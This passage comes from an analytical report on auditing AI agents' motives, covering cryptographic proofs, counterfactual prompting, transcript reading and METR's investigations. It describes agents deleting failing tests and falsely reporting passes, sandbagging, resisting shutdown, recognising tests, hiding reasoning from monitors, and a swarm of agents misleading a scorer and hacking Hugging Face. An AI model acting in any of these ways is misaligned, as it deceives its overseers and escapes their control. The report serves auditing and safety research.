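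Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks one token, the model's most likely continuation of a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg built a competing system, so the comparison is not neutral. It still suggests that size alone no longer rules out zero-knowledge proofs, though long agent transcripts remain a problem.

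Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic to make exact proofs possible, and this can change how the model behaves. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of 1,319 answers to maths problems in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Both versions scored about the same, so a test of ability would show little difference. The change matters more to an auditor studying the model's tendencies. Unless the developer also gives customers the whole-number version, the proof would be about a model that behaves somewhat differently from the one they use.

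A proof also covers only what the developer puts into it, and South and colleagues concede that it is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A company could run 50 tests and publish a valid proof of the best result, so the auditor should choose the tests after the developer has committed to its weights. For the invoice agent, a proof could show that the model wrote a command to delete three tests, but not that the command ran. South and colleagues say that proving the execution of code a model has written would be much harder.

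### Proofs about training data

To learn whether training caused a behaviour, an auditor needs to know that the training records are real. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could prove which data produced a model. The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training code, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much compute as the original, so Choi and colleagues combine three checks that need less.

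The auditor can rerun a few short stretches of training between checkpoints and see whether the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. The weights never match exactly, because hardware adds small random differences.

For the remaining stretches, the auditor can use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. If *L* is the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts a piece of text, then its memory of a passage is

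memory = (average *L* on text it has never seen) − (*L* on the passage)

In experiments, this number peaked at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on the passage, then gradually fell. If the developer claims to have used one batch but used another, the peak for the claimed batch should be missing.

The developer must also fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. Otherwise it could choose starting weights close to those of the finished model and invent a harmless training history that leads from one to the other.

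These checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing power used in training, or $1.3 million for a run that cost $100 million. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The auditor sees all the data and the weights, so the developer has to trust the auditor completely. The tests caught every attack published at the time, but they aren't guaranteed to catch new ones.

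For the invoice agent, the method's most serious weakness is that it will almost certainly miss a change to only a few pieces of data. A developer could probably remove a few hundred rewarded deletions from a very large training record without being caught. The experiments covered models learning to predict text, so an auditor would also need a separate way to check the rewards.

Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the data and weights, but so far researchers have tried them only on parts of training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Its proofs took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also reaches 13 billion parameters, taking about 131 seconds to prove a 512-token check. Training a leading model involves trillions of tokens, so an auditor could check only a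 very small sample this way.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Cryptography is only part of what makes access secure. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and drew up a matrix that sets types of access against types of risk. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps significantly, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

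| Type of access | Model theft | Rebuilding a similar model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing weights and activations | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
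| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The full matrix also covers system settings, tools and computing infrastructure. It rates the risks of stolen passwords, access that outlasts the audit, and the use of a model to cause real-world harm. Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk. They rank the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, and queries and test results as the least dangerous.

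Retraining a model, as Charnock and colleagues propose, is one of the best ways for auditors to study it, but the access this requires could also allow tampering or theft. Giving auditors a disposable copy in a sealed environment would remove most of the tampering risk, because no customer would use the altered version. The theft risk would remain, but enclaves and computers that block exports can reduce it.

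The paper matches each risk with safeguards. Developers would provide enclaves, "no-export environments", interfaces limited to the agreed task, and passwords that expire automatically. Developers and auditors would share responsibility for vetting staff, logging and reviewing sessions, destroying data after the audit, and reporting breaches. Most of this is standard security practice, and a developer that refuses access on security grounds should have to explain why these measures would not be enough.

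Some of the safeguards would make audits worse. A developer that reviews session logs can see what the auditors are looking for, which is why the European Commission can order a provider to switch such logging off. Alternatively, an independent custodian could hold the logs and release them only after a suspected breach. An interface limited to the agreed task prevents auditors from following up anything unexpected.

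The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the incidents in the paper did not happen during audits. The paper also doesn't estimate how much each safeguard would lower a rating, so a developer cannot use it to show that a particular arrangement is safe enough. RUSI produced it with Google's support, and it doesn't cover access by regulators.

### Searching for a motive without knowing the question

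To use an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor has to turn the question into a precise calculation. It is easy to write code that counts how many attempts deleted a test and received full reward, but hard to write code that explains why the agent deleted the tests, because the auditor doesn't yet know what to count.

In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI first thought that its agents were trying to steal answers. If METR had been limited to querying an enclave for the number of transcripts that mentioned answer keys, a high count would have seemed to confirm this, and METR would never have read the reasoning that suggested another explanation.

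The methods also differ in how easily an auditor can follow up a surprise:

| Method | Largest language model tried | What a new question requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Current leading models | Another file, if the developer has made it available |
| Remote interface | Current leading models for queries; open models for white-box work | New code, if the interface can run it |
| Enclave | 8 billion parameters in the prototype | New test code and another run |
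| Commitment to a log | Any size | Opening more entries |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a result | 400 billion parameters, for short passages | An exact definition and new proofs |
| Proof about training data | 1 billion parameters, or 13 billion for parts of training | Checks on other parts of the run |

Each answer an enclave gives an auditor reveals something about the secret, and a long enough series could reveal most of it. A developer would therefore have to limit the number or detail of the answers. An auditor could in principle ask hundreds of questions, using each answer to choose the next question, but the limit would probably end that search just as it became useful.

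Auditors would do better to explore the evidence first and prove claims about it afterwards. An auditor of the invoice agent could read a few hundred transcripts in a reading room and notice that the agent often mentions the program that scores its work. The auditor could then write code to find every attempt in which the agent tampered with that program, and run it in an enclave over the whole training log. The enclave would publish the number of attempts and their average reward, along with a hash showing that it had used the log the developer committed to a year earlier. Readers could check the count without seeing the log, though they would still have to trust that the log was complete.

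This works only if the developer lets someone read the transcripts, so the cryptography cannot replace the access that auditors have been negotiating for. Developers can commit to their logs now, with little effort and before anyone knows what to ask, but they also have to keep the logs, because no one can recover a deleted transcript from its hash.

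## Inferring motives from behaviour alone

An auditor without logs or training records can still run experiments. With black-box access to the invoice agent, the auditor can write its instructions, supply the faulty code, decide what its tools return, and watch what it does. The auditor can also repeat the same episode hundreds of times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human suspect.

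### Finding where the explanations disagree

An auditor can tell two motives apart from behaviour alone only if they would lead the model to act differently in some situation. The auditor has to think of that situation and build it, which is harder than testing ability. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts tests of what a model can do with alignment tests, which must determine whether it will actually misbehave.

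UK AISI found, for example, that models in the Claude 4.5 family were more likely to refuse certain kinds of safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. One possible explanation is that the models were protecting themselves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports another: Anthropic later examined similar cases and found that the model may have interpreted the requests as attempts to trick it into bypassing its safeguards. These explanations lead to different predictions about a request that has nothing to do with AI but is worded like a trick. The model should refuse it if it is wary of tricks, but not if it is only protecting itself.

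Researchers often offer several explanations for the same behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human instinct to protect others, or have a general aversion to harming other agents, or have something like "AI solidarity". An auditor could begin to distinguish between these explanations by threatening an ordinary program instead of a model. If the models protected the program too, their behaviour could be explained without AI solidarity.

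### Changing one feature of the prompt

In *counterfactual prompting*, the auditor reruns an episode with one feature of the prompt changed and compares how often the behaviour occurs. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, giving its output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

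Suppose an auditor runs the invoice agent 400 times on the same kind of task. In half the runs, the prompt states that a program will grade the agent on its test results. The other half leaves this out. The agent deletes failing tests in 40 of the 200 graded runs (20%) and 6 of the 200 ungraded runs (3%). The difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

0.17 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) = 0.17 ± 0.06

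or about 11 to 23 points. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

This result most strongly supports the hypothesis that the agent pursues a passing score, because that hypothesis predicted more deletions when the score counted. It counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that the agent thought the tests were obsolete, because a grade has no bearing on whether a test is obsolete. But the agent may still have misread the request by taking the mention of a grade to mean that the customer cared most about a full pass and that removing tests was therefore acceptable.

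The experiment does not rule out deception either. An engineer would read the agent's report in both versions, and an agent that aimed to look competent would have more to gain from a false report when a grade depended on it. Rerunning the graded task with nobody reading the report would test this. A ban on changing tests would check for the second kind of misreading. If the agent obeyed the ban but altered the program that counts the tests, misreading would no longer be a good explanation.

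The auditor should write these predictions down before running any tests. Someone who tries 20 irrelevant changes to a prompt, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of mistaking at least one of them for a cause.

### The 2025 re-examination of apparent self-preservation

Researchers at Google DeepMind used this method in 2025 to re-examine the case of the models that disabled their own shutdown while solving maths problems. In the original experiment, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had warned the models partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

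| Condition | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

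The researchers counted a run as a failure to comply even if the model only tried to save its answers before the shutdown, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

A drive to survive and a conflict between two instructions both predict resistance in the first condition, but they predict different behaviour in the last two. If Gemini had resisted in order to survive, it should have resisted most when it faced replacement and still resisted once its task was done, but it did neither. The clearer instructions also removed the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

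This investigation is a good model for other audits because the researchers found a wording that made the problem go away and also tested their explanation in other ways. They raised the stakes to test for self-preservation, the explanation they doubted, and removed the conflict without changing the instructions. They did not claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival, or to have found a wording that would work elsewhere. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some models subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

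A deeper disagreement is about how reassuring the result is. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model might work out in each new session that it should avoid shutdown, without having any lasting wish to survive. An explicit instruction would solve only the cases that somebody had thought of. The reply is that if a model takes a goal from its instructions, people can change that goal by writing better instructions, whereas a goal that persists across sessions is much harder to control. Both points seem right. The experiment is good evidence about which fix would work in that environment, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do with instructions that left something out.

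### When several motives act together

The most detailed recent work of this kind is *Why Did My Model Do That?* by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues. They used only prompts and outputs, although they studied open models, whose chain of thought they could read. In one scenario, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a fundraising email to investors. It found a legal review in the company's files showing that the main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

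When the researchers replaced the surveillance with something harmless, the warnings stopped. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced the rate of warnings to 35%, and assuring the model that investors faced no risk reduced it to 54%. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of these factors together. The model therefore seems to have had several motives, with ethical concern the strongest.

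One factor can also hide the effect of another. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed the original warning rate (65% to 59%), but once the researchers had removed the other main reasons to warn, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. An auditor who tested each factor separately would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

Singh and colleagues then changed who would receive the email. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a regulator in 23% and the landlords in 11%. The researchers conclude that the model was mainly protecting people with money at stake, and that a purely ethical objection would have produced more even rates. This is plausible, but the model may also have warned the regulator less often because it was more reluctant to send a confidential document to someone who did no business with the company.

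A change to a prompt can also fail to do what the auditor intended. In another scenario, the model DeepSeek R1 took a maths test after reading that a score above 50% would lead its developers to erase its knowledge of arithmetic. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. The researchers suspected that it thought the user wanted a low score, so they added a sentence saying the test was meant to measure its maximum ability, but it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had noticed the sentence and given the warning more weight. More thorough changes reduced the rate to 4.2%. An auditor who could not read the reasoning might have stopped after the first change and wrongly concluded that the model was protecting itself.

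The same changes reduced deliberate underperformance by OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero, and Singh and colleagues say ambiguity fully explains the behaviour of both models. That claim is too strong for o3, because they could not see its full reasoning. Adding enough instructions might stop almost any misbehaviour, even in a model that does aim to avoid retraining, because the instructions may outweigh the motive. The researchers partly avoided this problem with one change that moved the warning into a record of edits, with a note that the developers had not meant the model to see it, and did not tell the model to try harder.

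### Varying the rewards and the stakes

An auditor can learn more by changing a factor in steps than by switching it on or off. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit its work. The library already contained many errors that blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

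If the model was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and its use did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If it mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on six such environments, concludes that the model is genuinely disposed towards less effort.

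The researchers also tested whether the model knew that its user would disapprove, by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model with something to hide to choose the narrower review more often after a workaround, but it never did. They treat this as weak evidence of innocence, because the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

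For the invoice agent, the auditor could make the test results count for none, a quarter, half or all of the grade. If deletions rose steadily with that share, this would support the idea that the agent pursues a passing score. If they jumped as soon as the prompt mentioned any grade, this would suggest that the word itself matters, perhaps because it makes the task look like an exam.

### What a thousand clean runs leave open

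Gemini's 1,000 compliant runs do not show that it would never resist. If a behaviour has a true rate of *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). After 1,000 runs with no resistance, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.3%, so a service that handled 100,000 runs a day could have up to 300 cases of resistance daily. To lower that limit to one case a day, the auditor would need about 300,000 runs with no resistance.

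Even these figures assume that the test runs resemble real use. If all 1,000 runs repeat a single task, the limit applies only to that task. Small samples can reveal a strong cause, as the 30 attempts with Gemma did, but an event that never occurs in 30 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 10%.

Searching for bad behaviour can make it look more common than it is. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from its own automated search, because the search looked for interesting failures and often tailored the details to particular models. If the auditor adjusts the invoice task for a week until the agent deletes tests in half the runs, the result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it.

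### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model about itself is easy, and the answers are sometimes accurate. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful after further training on narrow bad examples. They rated themselves as more harmful than before, without seeing any of their own bad answers, and the ratings fell again after training corrected the behaviour. The ratings might reflect some knowledge of their own state, or they might be part of a role learned in training, since a model that has learned to play a villain will describe itself as one.

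Questioning a model is less useful to auditors when the model conceals a specific behaviour. AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret loyalties or flattery, that the models do not disclose when asked.

A model's answer can also look honest but be wrong about which reason mattered. In the funding scenario, Kimi K2.5 had to explain the edits it made to the email. It mentioned protecting investors in every run and legal compliance in 97%, but ethical concerns in only 84%, although removing the ethical content had reduced the warnings most. Making the model rank its motives changed its answer, and it put human rights first.

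Asking a model for predictions is more useful than asking it for reasons, because the auditor can check a prediction. The auditor could show the invoice agent its own episode, ask whether it would have deleted the tests if there had been no grade, and then run that version. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer questions of this kind, and the models improved even on types of cases that were not in their training. A model can answer such questions without any special insight into itself.

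### Open-ended probing and automated auditors

Experiments with prompts need a suspicion to test, but people can find behaviour that nobody suspected by using the system for a long time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) gave six agents email accounts, permanent file storage and command-line access, and put them on a live chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks making ordinary requests or trying to cause trouble. They found ten vulnerabilities and six kinds of safe behaviour.

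Such a study resembles real use and can reveal combinations of events that a planned test would miss. But it's hard to repeat, because each agent's memory depends on everything that has happened to it. An auditor should treat a surprising episode as a lead and then recreate it in a controlled experiment.

AI agents can now do much of this work. CHIVE, a system by Karvonen and colleagues, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An investigating model flags behaviour that looks odd, proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 experiments, and a separate model judges whether the results support the explanation. Each investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. In one, CHIVE traced a model's willingness to help an employee evade a safety review to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

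At that price an auditor could investigate thousands of oddities. The written explanations are less dependable than the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, and they rely only on whether each edit changed the behaviour. An auditor who uses such a system should do the same, and should rerun the important experiments on new tasks.

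### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported joint work with Apollo Research on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

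OpenAI and Apollo had also trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and the rate of these actions in their tests had fallen from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could account for some of the improvement. Ordinary training to improve ability had the same effect on test recognition. In conversations that resembled real use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI used a different method there, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the second was smaller. A black-box auditor could not have run the experiment on reasoning, because it required special access, which OpenAI gave Apollo.

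Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well newer models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports the same problem in Chinese models.

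These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. A model with this ability may never consider the question while it works. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that do not reason in writing mentioned being tested in under 1% of cases. The scores also depend on the material. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

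In another invented case, the invoice agent recognises 80% of an auditor's tasks as evaluations and deletes nothing in those. In the remaining 20%, it deletes tests 5% of the time, so the auditor sees an overall rate of 1%. If the agent never mistakes real work for an evaluation, customers see a rate of 5%.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, some of Google's Gemini models have worked out which bad action a test was looking for and then deliberately taken it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model always behaves worse in real use than in tests.

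To check whether suspecting a test changed Kimi K2.5's behaviour, Singh and colleagues compared runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test with runs in which it did not. It warned investors about equally often in both. They distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that infers what the test measures, since only the second has the information it needs to improve its result. The check is worth doing, but it cannot detect cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

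A better defence is to make the test almost identical to real work. The software firm that used the invoice agent could supply past sessions in which repairs had failed, and the auditor could let the agent continue from the point of failure. This would give the agent fewer clues that it was being tested, but the auditor would need records that black-box access does not include.

Tests can also miss a problem because they never create the situation that triggers it. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models later showed in real cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Anthropic had far more than black-box access, so outside auditors who can only prompt a model should expect to miss such problems more often.

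### Whether the motive is more than a description

A sceptic may object that none of this is evidence about motives. The auditor has observed that deletions increase when a prompt mentions a grade, and has described this as "pursuing a passing score". On this view, the model may contain nothing that corresponds to that description. It may have no lasting disposition and may only behave differently in different situations.

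The usual reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we can treat a system as if it had aims whenever doing so helps us predict what it will do. People do this when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. This is enough for an audit, because a description that correctly predicts whether the agent will tamper with the next checker is useful whatever causes the behaviour.

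Behaviour supports a claim about a model's motive only as far as the claim's predictions have been tested. "The agent pursues a passing score" and "the agent pursues a passing score when it thinks nobody will check" may both fit every run the auditor has observed, yet predict very different behaviour after release. An auditor who attributes a motive to a model should therefore list the situations in which the prediction held and the untested ones in which a rival explanation would predict something else.

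## Reading reasoning and transcripts for motives

A black-box auditor has to think of each possible motive in advance and build a test for it. A model's written reasoning can reveal a possible explanation that nobody had considered. Suppose the invoice agent's raw chain of thought, just before it deleted the three tests, read: "Repairs not working. Grader only counts failures. Remove the files, report all passing." The auditor would learn that the agent had the grader in mind and planned the false report before it acted, which the engineer could not have learned from the report itself. If the agent had instead written that the tests looked obsolete, the auditor would start with a different hypothesis.

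A transcript also records actions, so an auditor can compare what the agent wrote with what it did. If the agent wrote that it would run all the tests but never did, its later commands may show whether it forgot or changed its mind.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured the advantage on a problem much like the deleted tests. They studied a coding agent that had learned to make tests pass without solving the task. A monitoring model that could read the agent's reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the agent's actions caught about 60%.

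### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had presumably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

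In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a way to reconcile those figures with the finding that a monitor caught 95% of cheating. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so the reasoning it writes may be an added justification. On a harder task, the model needs to work through the steps in writing, and it struggles to keep a hidden plan out of the text without substantial help.

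The invoice agent tried several repairs before it deleted anything, so it probably did much of its planning in its written reasoning. An auditor can put some trust in that text as evidence of the plan. But the agent might never need to write down why it put a passing score ahead of an honest report. METR similarly argued that Opus 4 could have learned not to mention certain goals.

Training can also teach a model to write acceptable reasoning. When Baker and colleagues penalised their agent for writing about cheating, it kept cheating at a significant rate but often stopped mentioning it. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a developer has graded or penalised a model's reasoning. This is one of the facts Anthropic initially got wrong in 2025.

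The text itself may become harder to read. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. Before relying on Astra's transcripts, an investigator should check how often its reasoning mentions behaviour already known from its actions. In a LessWrong discussion of slightly older models, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, commenters disagreed about the trend. One thought recent models' text was already getting harder to parse and feared the problem would become much worse within a year. Another found recent reasoning only somewhat more compressed than that of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and worried more that a group of agents would divide up a harmful plan, so that no single transcript contained unmistakable evidence of it.

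Reasoning is therefore more useful for suggesting a motive than for proving one. If the invoice agent writes about the grader, the auditor can remove the grader and rerun the task. This tests the explanation without assuming that the written reasoning was faithful.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had raw reasoning from several developers at once for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report. It wanted to know whether the agents that companies used internally could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

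Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also answered a questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR also used its own tests of public models, published documents, and the results of an exercise in which it had probed Anthropic's defences from the inside. It then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

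METR sorted the evidence into *means* (the harmful actions that agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them), and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. It expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

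METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. The finding on motive drew on incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder counts 44 such incidents in the report, including cases where agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results or tried to cover their tracks. METR rated each incident by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was. One of its main findings was that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

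"Motive" here means only an agent's reason for a particular action. An agent might start an unauthorised copy of itself because that would help it finish a task, without any lasting wish to escape control. The 44 incidents make this kind of task-related motive quite believable, but they provide little evidence about whether agents have a lasting wish to escape control. They also cannot show how often agents behave this way, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each incident.

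The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR criticised the other terms. Any company could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers would have seen the same four names even if a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report and withdrawn.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that the companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims. To protect its relationships, METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering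 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

All this makes the report a poor guide to which company had the most worrying agents, but it gives no reason to doubt the main conclusion, which was unflattering to the companies. The freedom from a veto did not become standard. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the next month, it again needed OpenAI's approval for the text.

### What happened at Hugging Face

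In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work in isolation, but on July 8 some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents took part over the next five days. On July 11 agents broke into Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

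About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let the researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. They planned to spend two days on site but returned twice, for six days in total. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On August 26 they published a 91-page report, and OpenAI released its own 37-page technical report the same day (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

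### How the team inferred a motive

The transcripts and messages cast doubt on people's first assumption, that the agents wanted to steal answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. If they had wanted only correct flags, they would have had little reason to attack anybody.

The agents didn't think it was enough. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in an unintended way. This was a reasonable reading, but OpenAI had not turned on any such check. By July 10, before the attack began, most of the messages were about ways to mislead the scorer. The search for material at Hugging Face grew out of that work.

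The investigators then looked at what individual agents had written. They had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals and label every reason each agent gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
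| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows are too close to show which motive was the main one. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both reasons. When the AI system had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent could want other agents' transcripts in order to learn how the scorer had treated them.

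The motive of the agent that led the attack, for example, is hard to determine. It wrote that it might retrieve earlier agents' logs for its own exact task, and that even failed attempts could contain something new. Those statements fit a search for a solution at least as well as an interest in the scorer. Many other agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful to share.

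The main conclusion still seems right, because the labels are not the only evidence for it. The agents had also worked on the scorer earlier, and they could already produce correct flags. A stronger test would have been to rerun the agents and tell them that only the flag counted. Agents worried about the scorer should then have submitted the flag and stopped. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted it from research access, so the investigators could not query it. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but its behaviour might not have matched that of the model behind most of the attack.

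### Motives the simple explanation leaves out

Pursuing a passing score does not explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help others. Some of these volunteers had less to lose, because they had already seen a flag in an unintended way and believed the scorer would fail them. One wrote that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". But other agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and the investigators noticed no agents that tried to use others' work without contributing.

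An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. The agreement did not allow the team to investigate that explanation.

The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering, and the other agent complied. Outputs alone would not have separated agents that missed the boundary from those that saw it and crossed it. That difference is important when a developer chooses a remedy, since a clearer rule would do little to change the behaviour of an agent that already knows the rule.

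The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

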